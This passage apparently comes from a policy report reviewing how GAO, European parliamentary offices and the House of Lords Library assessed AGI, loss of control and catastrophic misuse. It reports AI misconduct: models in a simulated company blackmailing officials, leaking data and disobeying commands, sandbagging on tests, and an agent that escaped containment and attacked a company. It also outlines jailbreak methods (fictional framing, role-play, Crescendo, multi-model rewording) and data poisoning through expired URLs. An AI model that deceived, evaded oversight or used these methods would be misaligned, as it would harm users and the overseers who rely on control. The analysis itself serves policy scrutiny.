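The report is better on how users get round a model's safeguards. A model will usually refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but it may comply if the user asks for a story in which a character builds one. Trying this takes no technical skill. GAO also described data poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model's behaviour through its training data. Developers collect much of that data from lists of web addresses, some of which expire. An attacker can cheaply buy a few expired addresses and post new material there, including a pattern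 that makes the trained model misbehave whenever the pattern appears in its input. The developer is unlikely to notice this material among millions or trillions of pieces of data.

### Evidence that developers control

In the October 2024 report, GAO attributed many of its statements about safety to the companies, with phrases such as "developers state" or "one developer noted". GAO wrote that "we did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices". The statements show that several companies claim to run certain tests, but not what the models did in those tests or whether a bad result ever stopped a release. Developers told GAO that evaluations may lead them to delay a model, but GAO gives no example.

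Agreement among the companies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies, the White House commitments and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI are not three independent sources. The commitments already included testing for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and for self-replication. GAO decided which practices were common by reading the executive order, which names the same dangers, and literature that the developers provided. GAO also adapted its diagrams of red teaming and of attacks on safeguards from OpenAI's material.

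GAO listed five benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to score models. They measure general reasoning, mathematical problem solving, grade-school arithmetic, graduate-level knowledge and programming. An expert told GAO that benchmarks can help measure how harmful a model may be, but none of these five tests dangerous abilities. GAO also reported that no common standards exist for running benchmarks and that the questions can leak into a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

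Developers acknowledged that their models are not fully reliable and that attackers keep finding new ways past the safeguards. These admissions deserve more trust than the companies' assurances, because companies gain little by making them. GAO added that companies might not advertise their models' limits at release. Experts told GAO that red teaming can miss flaws and that developers might not use multidisciplinary teams on all their models.

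Some results were already public. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that outside testers had given an early version a little money and access to cloud computers to see whether it could earn more and set up copies of itself. They found it ineffective at this. GAO mentioned this kind of test but gave no results. In one sentence on this experiment, GAO could have told Congress what the danger is and how far a 2023 model was from it, using the kind of company document it was already reading.

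GAO gets much firmer evidence from federal agencies than from private companies, because it has a legal right to agencies' records but generally depends on companies' cooperation. In the fourth report in the series, published in July 2025, GAO reported that officials at 10 of 12 selected agencies thought existing federal policy might hinder their use of generative AI. In an audit of how agencies buy AI, GAO made four recommendations to departments including Defense and Homeland Security, and the agencies agreed with all of them. Here GAO could compare what officials told it with the agencies' written policies.

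The difference also affects which questions GAO asks. Its quality standards require enough evidence to meet a report's stated objectives. In both 2024 reports, GAO set out to describe how companies develop AI, and interviews and company papers are adequate evidence for that. They would not be adequate for estimating how likely a model is to escape control, so GAO has a reason to choose descriptive questions.

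### The April 2025 report

The third report, *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, is where the senators might have expected an answer about extreme risks. GAO began it in November 2023 and finished it in April 2025, according to EPTA's project database. 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water* quotes GAO's description of how its staff interviewed federal officials and researchers from universities and industry, held a meeting of experts, attended AI conferences, and reviewed literature, including federal agency documents. The report is 47 pages long.

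GAO named five risks to people, which the trade news site MeriTalk lists as follows:

- unsafe systems
- lack of data privacy
- cybersecurity concerns
- unintentional bias
- lack of accountability

In the summary, GAO said that unsafe systems may produce inaccurate information or undesirable content, or enable malicious behaviour. It declined to make "definitive statements" about any of the five risks because generative AI is changing rapidly and private developers "do not disclose some key technical information".

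Both reasons are sound. GAO's staff could not inspect the leading models' training data, and models changed during the 17 months they spent on the report. GAO also gave a more fundamental reason, which disclosure would not remove. Generative AI systems are largely "black boxes", and even their designers do not fully understand how they produce outputs. Developers therefore have a limited ability to anticipate safety problems and can only mitigate them "as they arise", according to the passage MeriTalk quotes.

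The method GAO describes, of dealing with problems once they appear, fails for loss of control, though GAO did not draw this conclusion. Developers can correct a chatbot that gives bad medical advice after the first complaints, but they may have no opportunity to correct a system that has copied itself beyond anyone's reach.

GAO's one sentence on the subject presents loss of control as a safety risk that might emerge, and gives the example of an AI system that threatens its users. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened several people in February 2023, and within days Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Microsoft could still change the chatbot or switch it off, so GAO used the term loosely enough to cover offensive output from a system that remained under its operator's control.

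The example has some value as a warning that a company may release a system without knowing how it will behave, since Microsoft had not intended the threats. But it does not show why a capable system might resist correction, which Häggström had explained to the European Parliament seven years earlier, or what would make such resistance succeed. The report rates "described" for loss of control.

GAO's main findings mention "the enabling of malicious behavior" and refer generally to national security, but they do not specifically mention misuse for mass harm. The report is therefore rated "not mentioned" on that topic.

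### Whether any option answers the sentence

GAO's policy options include doing nothing new, so a reader has to compare any action with the present course. The table lists the three options for human effects, with an assessment in the last column of what each could do about a system that escapes control.

| Option | What it involves | Drawback that GAO gives | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
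| Maintain the status quo | The government continues its current efforts | These efforts may not address the specific effects of generative AI, and some are not fully in place | None beyond measures that already exist |
| Encourage the use of AI frameworks | Developers write acceptable use policies; the government promotes voluntary frameworks from GAO and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Testing and independent review may be insufficient, costly and slow; frameworks may not keep up with new technology | Indirect, through NIST's guidance on switching systems off |
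| Share best practices and establish standards | Industry and standards organisations identify where standards would help most | Agreement among many public and private bodies takes time and money | Only if those organisations choose the subject |

None of the options mentions loss of control. An acceptable use policy sets out what customers may do with a product, so it helps against a customer who wants to threaten someone but not against a product that makes threats on its own.

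On a generous reading, the frameworks offer more. Under NIST's framework, organisations should have ways to override or deactivate an AI system that behaves differently from its intended use, and should make someone responsible for doing so. NIST's companion document on generative AI, from July 2024, includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its 12 risks. A member of Congress who followed GAO's reference to NIST would therefore find guidance on both kinds of extreme risk. But the guidance is voluntary, and it assumes that deactivating a system will work. GAO also warned that the frameworks might not cover the effects of new developments.

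GAO handled missing environmental information differently. Companies generally do not report how much energy and water their models use, so GAO staff collected outside estimates. They reported that new data centres often need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 to 800,000 households, and that training one of Meta's models had emitted 8,930 tonnes of carbon. They also included better data collection as a separate option, under which developers could disclose details of their models, infrastructure and energy use.

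The options for human effects include no equivalent, although undisclosed information was one of GAO's two reasons for saying so little about them. GAO could have offered an option to collect the results of dangerous-capability tests, though companies regard some of them as secret. It could also have cited a source inside the government. NIST's AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested an Anthropic model before release and published findings in November 2024, then did the same with an OpenAI model a month later. The tests covered biology and cyberattacks. GAO's main findings include no such results.

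Senator Markey, one of the requesters, welcomed the report's findings on costs to "our climate and our communities" in a statement six days after publication (Senator Markey's office, 2025). He urged colleagues to pass a bill on AI's environmental effects but did not mention the question about extinction.

### The Spotlights on agents and malicious use

In September 2025 GAO published another two-page *Science & Tech Spotlight*, this time on AI agents, the kind of AI for which loss of control is easiest to imagine. It opens with policymakers' concerns about misuse, unintended consequences and lost jobs, and states that current agents are limited to specific purposes, such as software development.

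"Unintended consequences" could mean anything from an agent ordering the wrong printer paper to an agent disabling its own monitoring. Because the phrase is so broad, the Spotlight is rated "not mentioned" for loss of control and for misuse for mass harm. Its emphasis on narrow purposes does not settle whether agents pose such risks, since autonomous replication largely involves setting up servers and installing software, which is close to the work that GAO says agents already do.

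GAO's December 2025 Spotlight is entirely about malicious use and explains three ways to get past a model's safeguards. A user can ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Another method, called Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, so that no single request looks dangerous. An attacker can also use two or more AI systems together, one to reword a harmful request and another to judge the attempts, until a version succeeds.

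The harms GAO lists are advice on building weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes, encouragement of self-harm, deepfakes, biased answers and leaks of private data. As an example of weapons advice, it reports that researchers said they had obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon a day after a new system's release. Its example of a cyberattack is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information. Generative AI could make phishing more than 95% cheaper, according to an academic study.

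An incendiary device can kill people in one building, and cheap phishing can take a little money from each of many people, but neither causes harm on a catastrophic scale. The Spotlight does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or attacks on power or water supplies, so it rates "not mentioned" for misuse for mass harm. The word "weapons" could include biological, chemical and nuclear ones, but GAO does not suggest that it does.

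GAO therefore told Congress more about weapons of this kind in one clause in June 2023 than in its entire December 2025 briefing on malicious use. Developers had become more worried in the meantime. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Both companies announced this publicly, so secrecy does not explain why the briefing left the subject out.

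A two-page Spotlight has little room, and GAO may have preferred examples that had already occurred. Spotlights end with questions for policymakers, such as how auditing tools might promote security research, and do not list options with their drawbacks, so this one could not have reached the top level of the scale whatever it covered.

GAO's most useful observation is that developers' incentives are "primarily focused on improving performance", with security coming after. This partly answers the senators' 2023 question about how commercial pressure affects the time companies spend on testing, but GAO gave no figures for that time. The observation also bears on GAO's method, because a company that has little incentive to fix a problem also has little incentive to describe it fully to GAO.

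The Congressional Research Service briefed Congress on biological risks, which GAO's Spotlight had left out. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* cites NIST on the possibility that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools would not detect. It also reports Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that some users had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not allege that they meant harm. Like GAO, the research service used a company's report about its own models.

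### AI as a competition between countries

GAO's largest recent AI project is *A Framework to Assess U.S. Competitiveness and Inform Policy Options*, which it developed from June 2024 to May 2026 at the request of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Chuck Schumer and Todd Young. The same four senators had hosted a series of private forums on AI in 2023, including one about "doomsday scenarios". GAO used a literature search, interviews, a survey of experts, and meetings with 24 of them.

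The framework is a procedure for other analysts, who choose an outcome that policymakers care about, select indicators for it, analyse the data and develop policy options. GAO groups the indicators under science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. The worked example ranks countries by their ability to influence global AI standards.

GAO treats risk in this framework mainly as something that could hold a country back. It wrote that to be competitive the United States needs to consider the risks of using AI, "such as job dislocation and increased energy consumption", and added data privacy in the introduction. The framework therefore gets a rating of "not mentioned" for both loss of control and misuse for mass harm. An analyst could choose safety as the outcome, since GAO allows societal goals. But GAO presents falling behind as the main danger, while Brundage and Metzinger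 had warned the European Parliament in 2018 that the race would lead countries to neglect safety.

GAO also publishes a series on technologies whose effects are further off. *On the Horizon* (2024) covers gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics, and *On the Horizon* (2026) covers neural implants, general purpose robots and the removal of space debris. AGI would suit this series, which does not require a technology to be finished, but GAO has not yet chosen it as a subject.

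GAO's next AI assessment is about cyberattacks. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment* lists a start date of May 2026 and an expected end in 2026, and doesn't link to a finished report. GAO plans to ask how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders use it and what difficulties they face, and which policy options, if any, could help. An attack that cut off a region's electricity would fall under the question about attackers, but the questions about defence concern protecting information systems, so GAO could complete the assessment as planned without considering harm on that scale.

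## Short briefings and joint reports from parliamentary offices since 2023

After ChatGPT's release, members of parliament wanted quick explanations, and GAO and other offices responded with a few pages each. Fifteen members of the EPTA network each wrote a chapter of two to eight pages for EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which came out less than four weeks before the Bletchley summit.

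### Fifteen chapters on generative AI

The report had four themes (democracy, health, education and work), and most contributors wrote about one of them. The network also asked members of parliament six questions, such as what first came to mind when they heard "generative artificial intelligence". None of the questions was about more advanced AI, though some were open enough for a member to raise it. Few members answered. Austria received two of a possible five replies, Switzerland two of four and Portugal none, so the answers are weak evidence of what Europe's legislators thought of AGI.

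The table gives the passage in each chapter that comes closest to discussing AGI or loss of control. None of the fifteen chapters mentions misuse for mass harm.

| Chapter | Main subject | Closest passage | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Democracy | Military use as a sensitive policy area | Not mentioned |
| Catalonia | Education | "True AI"; the March 2023 pause letter | Not mentioned |
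| Denmark | Democracy | Disinformation from foreign regimes | Not mentioned |
| European Parliament | Regulation | Unexpected abilities in models; the pause letter | Not mentioned |
| France | AI in general | Superintelligence as a fantasy | Set aside |
| Germany | AI in general | Public fear of uncontrollable AI | Described |
| Greece | Work | Algorithms that hire and dismiss people | Not mentioned |
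| Japan | Education | Threats to white-collar jobs and democracy | Not mentioned |
| Lithuania | Work | The state's duty to protect people from AI risks | Not mentioned |
| Netherlands | Work | A footnote on technology experts' concerns | Not mentioned |
| Norway | Democracy | Power of American AI companies | Not mentioned |
| Portugal | Work | "AGI", meaning generative AI | Not mentioned |
| Sweden | Democracy | Overconfidence in the technology | Not mentioned |
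| Switzerland | Democracy | Deepfakes as a threat to institutions | Not mentioned |
| United Kingdom | Work | Plans for a summit on AI safety | Not mentioned |

In the French chapter, OPECST stated that superintelligence was not a risk in the short to medium term and might never become one. It called the imminence of superintelligence, "prophesied by several media figures", "just a fantasy". OPECST cited nobody for this. Geoffrey Hinton, who had warned about superintelligence, had said in May 2023 that AI might overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, though he had little confidence in the forecast. A legislator could reasonably reject that forecast, but would not learn from the chapter that a leading scientist had made it.

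When OPECST told its European colleagues in the chapter that superintelligence was a fantasy, the French parliament had only recently requested the inquiry that led to OPECST's 2024 report, and the rapporteurs had not yet made their trips abroad. They later took the more open view that AGI was possible in the medium or long term.

The German chapter, by TAB, barely qualifies as "described". TAB reported a March 2023 survey in which most respondents feared that AI could eliminate jobs or become uncontrollable. In a second survey, cited in a footnote, only a third feared job losses, and one of the main fears was AI as a threat to humanity. TAB did not discuss why the surveys differed or whether the fears were justified. Legislators can use such surveys to learn what voters worry about, but not to judge how dangerous AI is.

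The Catalan and European Parliament chapters both mention the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, but they describe its demand differently. STOA, writing for the European Parliament, correctly reported a call to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. CAPCIT, the Catalan parliament's advisory board, described a moratorium on the public release of generative AI until regulation was in place. A ban on release would protect the public from faulty products, but companies could still train stronger systems, and a system could in principle escape control before its release. Neither chapter explains why the signatories wanted a pause, although the letter included the question of whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

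CAPCIT also came closest to defining AGI. It wrote that a "true AI" should do what humans do, both physically and intellectually. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI, because a system that matched people at all office work but could not do physical tasks such as folding laundry would fail. CAPCIT thought that language models might be only one component of true AI because they reasoned poorly and lacked common sense, but it cited no source for this. It also said that ChatGPT had 1.5 billion parameters, which was the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion.

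STOA had a better source, OpenAI's own account of GPT-4's risks, but used little of it. Its chapter linked to the account and mentioned that GPT-4 was better than earlier models at giving "illicit advice". It left out the account's section on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, which GAO later overlooked. STOA credited its short discussion of the pause to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, which was itself a short summary.

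The term "AGI" appears in the report's Portuguese chapter, where it stands for "Artificial Generative Intelligence". The chapter states that trade unions had no relevant position on AGI, by which it means chatbots. To assess what the technology might do, it uses answers from ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The two gave similar answers, and the chapter concludes that the effects could be anticipated. But developers train such models on much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence.

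In the main text of the Dutch chapter, the Rathenau Instituut wrote only that members had raised the issues of privacy and copyright. A footnote covers a member's question to the government on "the concerns of hundreds of tech pundits".

The editors' summary mentions human-like machine intelligence only as something that part of the public wrongly saw in ChatGPT, a "misperception" that scientists had warned against. This was a fair point about ChatGPT in 2023, but a legislator who read only the summary would not learn that other scientists were warning that AI might really reach that level.

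### Short papers from POST, TAB and the Rathenau Instituut

Six weeks after the Bletchley summit, POST published a general introduction to AI, *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* (Gajjar, 2023). It lists nine kinds of harm and challenge. The third is "potential existential risks", between false information and data security. A footnote gives a definition from a Cambridge research centre, "risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse". Gajjar cited nine works for the whole list, so a reader cannot tell which of them supports the item on existential risk.

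None of the nine headings in the explainer's chapter on concerns is about existential risk, though they include hardware supply and the working conditions of people who label data. According to the overview, experts have "varying views on if, how and when" future AI is achievable. A member who read the overview and the list would know that someone thinks AI might cause extinction, but not how it could do so or how likely anyone considers it. POST's *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)* was the planned companion, and its abstract gives privacy, intellectual property and disinformation as examples of risks.

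TAB produced a study of ChatGPT for the Bundestag in 2023. According to its summary for EPTA, TAB foresaw a flood of poor texts, lost creative jobs, weaker skills, people mistaking chatbots for humans, and help for hackers. It also foresaw that developers could build systems that complete more and more tasks by themselves. Loss of control is easier to imagine with such systems, but the summary does not make that connection. The subject may come up again in a newer German project, listed by EPTA, on the potential and risks of AI agents.

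The Rathenau Instituut studied generative AI in 2023 for a policy paper that the Dutch government was writing. It planned to identify promising uses, examine risks to public values and set out policy options. This plan is close to what the top level of the four-level scale requires. It could cover loss of control, since safety is a public value, but it is better suited to harms to existing rights, such as privacy.

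STOA held a workshop on generative AI five days after the Bletchley summit ended. García Higuera (2023) reported on it later that month in *Generative AI*, under almost the same title as the EPTA report, "opportunities, risks and challenges".

These gaps are partly due to the short format and to the offices not running their own tests. Walter Peissl, who wrote the Austrian chapter, gave another reason. He wrote that an assessment body can respond quickly to a new product if it has already worked on something similar. His institute had spent years studying algorithms in welfare and employment, so it had plenty to offer on chatbots and jobs. Most offices had no comparable work on AGI because their earlier studies had set it aside or, like Boucher's, classed it as speculative, so the short papers had the same gaps as the long ones.

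### A research service's briefing on loss of control

The House of Lords Library, a research service, covered loss of control in far more detail than any of these offices, in a 15-minute briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, had asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. His question quoted Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, who had warned in October 2025 that autonomous AI might evade human oversight, but added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

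The Library's staff distinguished two ways people could lose control of AI. Passive loss of control happens when people stop overseeing AI properly, because its decisions are too fast or opaque, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate. Boucher's example of pilots who relied on automated controls is similar. Active loss of control happens when AI systems undermine oversight. Someone may have built them to be hard to control, or they may be misaligned with human intentions.

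As evidence for the active kind, the staff described an experiment in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a simulated company. Some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The briefing also explains "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

The briefing also helps readers judge how strong the evidence is. It states that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control, then reports the International AI Safety Report's finding that some systems show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so. It also includes the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 assessment that some of these abilities are improving. Readers can check each claim against its source, usually by page number.

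The range of sources is narrower than the number of footnotes suggests, since ten of the 18 notes in the part that explains the risk cite the International AI Safety Report. Relying on that report is sensible because many experts wrote it, but a peer who distrusted it would find little independent support. Another note follows the statement that some experts think future AI could evade control. It cites a government page on AI agents and page 7 of POST's explainer, where Gajjar defines autonomy but mentions no expert who holds that view. The staff may have meant the reference to cover only their definition of autonomous AI, but its position suggests otherwise.

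The Library then listed proposals from four organisations:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted compulsory tests before companies release general-purpose AI.
- RAND, an American research organisation, wanted a shared definition of loss of control, plans for containing an incident, and possibly a duty to report one.
- The Center for AI Safety wanted to keep autonomous AI out of energy and water systems, and to make cloud companies liable for escaped AI running on their computers.
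- ControlAI, a campaign group with the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, wanted a ban on developing superintelligence.

The staff gave no drawbacks for any of these, so the briefing is rated "described" for loss of control. Some drawbacks are easy to identify. For example, a cloud company liable for escaped AI would have a reason to inspect its customers' private work.

The Congressional Research Service, which wrote about AI and biological weapons in 2026, is also a research service. Research services may be more likely to cover such risks because one worried peer can prompt a briefing by putting a question before the House, whereas an assessment body usually chooses subjects that interest a whole committee or board.

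### Whether "experts disagree" informs a legislator

The Library's staff concluded that experts disagree about "when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk". This would be true whether 99 in 100 experts dismissed the danger or 99 in 100 expected it within five years. It also leaves unclear whether they disagree about how likely the danger is or about what counts as significant. Two experts could both put the chance at 2% and differ only on whether 2% is significant, which legislators can judge as well as they can.

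In the preceding sentences of the briefing, the staff wrote that nobody knows how quickly the dangerous abilities will improve, or whether AI systems would use them. A peer could ask about these two questions separately. Repeated capability evaluations can track the abilities, while experiments like the one with the simulated company give some evidence about whether systems would use them.

The briefing is weaker on superintelligence. The staff reported a "debate" on whether it could pose an existential risk and cited one magazine article on each side. One was by Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, and the other was by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, and colleagues, who wrote it in July 2023, more than two years before the briefing. Citing one article from each side gives an appearance of balance without showing how expert opinion divides, and the footnote does not identify either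 author's employer.

Whether a disagreement matters also depends on the decision. As an invented example, suppose that losing control of an AI system would cost the country £100 billion, and that either of two measures would halve the chance of this happening. A duty to report incidents, costing £100 million, would be worthwhile if the chance were above 0.2%, while a halt to the most advanced AI development, costing £10 billion, would be worthwhile only if it were above 20%.

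| Expert's estimate of the chance | Duty to report | Halt to development |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 30% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

The second and third experts' probability estimates differ by a factor of 30, but both experts would support the duty to report, so their disagreement matters only for the halt. A legislator who hears only that experts disagree might put off both measures. A larger harm would lower both thresholds, so someone who fears extinction would support the halt at a much smaller probability.

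The Library could have sorted the four organisations' proposals by how much the case for each depends on a particular forecast of the danger, without deciding which forecast was right. RAND's shared definition would impose little burden, and people with very different forecasts could support it. ControlAI's ban would impose a far greater burden, so the case for it depends heavily on who is right about the danger.

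The staff also cited a paper that described the disagreement more usefully, *Future risks of frontier AI*, which the UK Government published in October 2023. The paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely". It did not count the experts either, but it listed what such a threat would require: AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The Library left out both the phrase "highly unlikely" and most of this list. With the full list, a peer could have asked the minister how close current systems were to meeting each condition, and who was responsible for checking.

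## What changed after 2023, and how earlier statements have held up

The most recent major document on these risks from a legislature is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November. In it, British MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards for advanced AI. For example, officials have no legal right to examine a model before its release, and companies do not have to report incidents. The MPs wrote that the risks from misuse and loss of control may outpace people's ability to manage them. They also compared five approaches, from targeted laws to an international convention, and acknowledged that each has limitations on its own. On a generous reading, this puts the report at the top of the four-level scale for both risks.

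The table lists it with 19 earlier documents in date order. AGI is not a harm, so in the AGI column "described" means the document defines AGI or reports forecasts of it. A dash means no rating. The table leaves out studies on narrower subjects, such as the Swiss one on algorithmic decisions.

| Date | Document | AGI | Loss of control | Misuse for mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | OPECST, first AI report | Described | Described | – |
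| March 2018 | GAO, expert forum | Set aside | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| March 2018 | STOA, four essays | Described | Described | Described |
| March 2019 | STOA, two briefings | Described | Described | Not mentioned |
| March 2020 | STOA, ethics study | Described | Described | Described |
| June 2020 | STOA, AI study | Described | Described | Described |
| October 2020 | Bundestag commission | Set aside | Set aside | – |
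| June 2023 | GAO, generative AI briefing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Described |
| October 2023 | EPTA, 15 chapters | Described | Described | Not mentioned |
| December 2023 | POST, explainer | Described | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| February 2024 | Lords committee, language models | Described | Described | Assessed |
| June 2024 | GAO, commercial uses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
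| October 2024 | GAO, training and testing | Not mentioned | Described | Described |
| November 2024 | OPECST, second AI report | Described | Described | Described |
| April 2025 | GAO, human effects | Not mentioned | Described | Not mentioned |
| September 2025 | GAO, AI agents briefing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| December 2025 | GAO, malicious use briefing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
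| January 2026 | House of Lords Library, briefing | Described | Described | Not mentioned |
| May 2026 | GAO, competitiveness | – | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| November 2026 | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | – | Assessed | Assessed |

Legislative technology assessments did not discuss loss of control more often after ChatGPT's release. Five of the seven documents from 2017 to 2020 at least described it, compared with seven of the 13 since 2023. The share appears to have fallen because GAO, which has rarely discussed the subject, produced seven of the last 13 documents, whereas STOA produced four of the first seven. Excluding GAO, the share is five in six for both periods.

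Before ChatGPT, no document assessed any of the three subjects with evidence and options, the highest level on the scale. Two documents have done so since, both by British select committees. No assessment body has reached that level on anything in the table. GAO defined general AI in 2018 but left AGI out of its later work on generative AI.

These findings rest on 20 documents, eight of them by one office, and some of the ratings depend on a single sentence. GAO's October 2024 report counts as describing loss of control because it mentions tests for autonomous replication, and the EPTA report counts because of one of its 15 chapters. Rating both one level lower would reduce the later figure from seven to five. Of the bodies in the table, only GAO and OPECST have reports of their own from both periods, and OPECST's rating for loss of control is the same in each.

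### Debates, questions and campaigns

Members of parliament, especially at Westminster, gave the subject much more attention than their assessment bodies did. In December 2025 an MP asked how the government was monitoring superintelligence, and a peer asked what assessment it had made of the risks. The ministers Kanishka Narayan and Baroness Lloyd of Effra began their answers with the same sentence, which said that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". Narayan repeated it in January in reply to a question about AGI. Both ministers went on to say that the AI Security Institute, the renamed safety institute, was building an evidence base, but the reply to the peer contained no assessment of the risks.

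On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence, its second debate on such risks that month. The speeches are on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, argued that countries had agreed arms treaties in times as bad as the present or worse. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium was desirable but could not be achieved while Donald Trump was president.

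Lord Markham, another Conservative, made the sharpest objection. He said that superintelligence would need far fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be easier to hide, so a one-sided halt would leave North Korea or al-Qaeda free to develop it. His premise is doubtful because training the leading models takes enormous computing power, and RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 5% in Europe. A terrorist group might steal a model, but it could hardly train the first superintelligence in secret. The objection is stronger against a halt that left out China.

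Speakers also relied on figures that needed checking. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reported that 48% did. Lord Clement-Jones, also a Liberal Democrat, said that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009. Peers had four minutes each, so the mistakes are understandable, but an assessment body could have supplied the correct figures beforehand.

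Five days later, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked ministers what assessment they had made of when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, for the government, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that "most experts" expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and neither man named an expert. Lord Markham then asked whether Britain's best minds were preparing a forecast of their own, and Lord Leong replied with spending figures.

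Members of the European Parliament heard a similar case in Brussels that February, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. Stuart Russell, who had talked to OPECST's rapporteurs for their 2017 report, told the members that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. The overall chance would be lower unless their success is certain. The Italian member Brando Benifei called loss of control a real threat, and the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont saw momentum towards a moratorium. PauseAI campaigns for a pause and chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence of what the Parliament as a whole thinks. None of the members it quotes proposed a STOA study.

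Support for the ControlAI campaign also grew, from more than 100 British parliamentarians at the end of 2025 to more than 125 by late July 2026 (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The campaign wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. That month, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had left its secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The agent was reportedly outside for a week before OpenAI noticed.

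Events then moved quickly:

- On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee asked for an update on the escape and other matters, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).
- By mid-September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government said that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on a similar bill in the United States.
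- On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.
- On 19 November the Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to open what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber.

### Whether the interest led to an assessment

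None of the 20 documents in the table began as an assessment of AGI or superintelligence. Interest at Westminster led to a 15-minute briefing from a research service, a select committee report and, on 29 November 2026, a letter from the AI Security Institute to the prime minister. In 2023, two US senators asked GAO about extinction, and the closest GAO came to answering was one sentence on loss of control.

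One likely reason is that members put their questions to ministers, who answer by pointing to the government's own institute, whereas POST's staff and board initiate its studies. Campaigners who already want a ban also have little use for a study that might take a year and end with a list of options.

Speed probably matters too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to four companies and the AI Security Institute, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It finished its report four weeks later, while GAO took 17 months to produce its April 2025 report.

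A committee's remit can still keep catastrophic AI risk out of its reports. Sobel, who introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence. The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) in the same week as the letter about the bill, but the report's summary concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy.

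Several people have asked for a proper assessment, and the earliest proposal covered here came seven weeks before ChatGPT's release. In *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* (2022), the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to direct GAO's technology team to assess catastrophic risks from AI, including misinformation, cyberattacks, the safety of critical infrastructure, and AGI. It cited two forecasts that gave a 50% chance of transformative or human-level AI by 2055 and 2060, and concluded that Congress might have only a decade or two to prepare.

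GAO later covered misinformation and critical infrastructure in its own way and is now working on AI and cyberattacks, but it has not taken up AGI. The proposal's reading list was too narrow. All four research groups that the foundation recommended specialised in the future or governance of AI, and an office that answers to both parties would have needed to read sceptics too.

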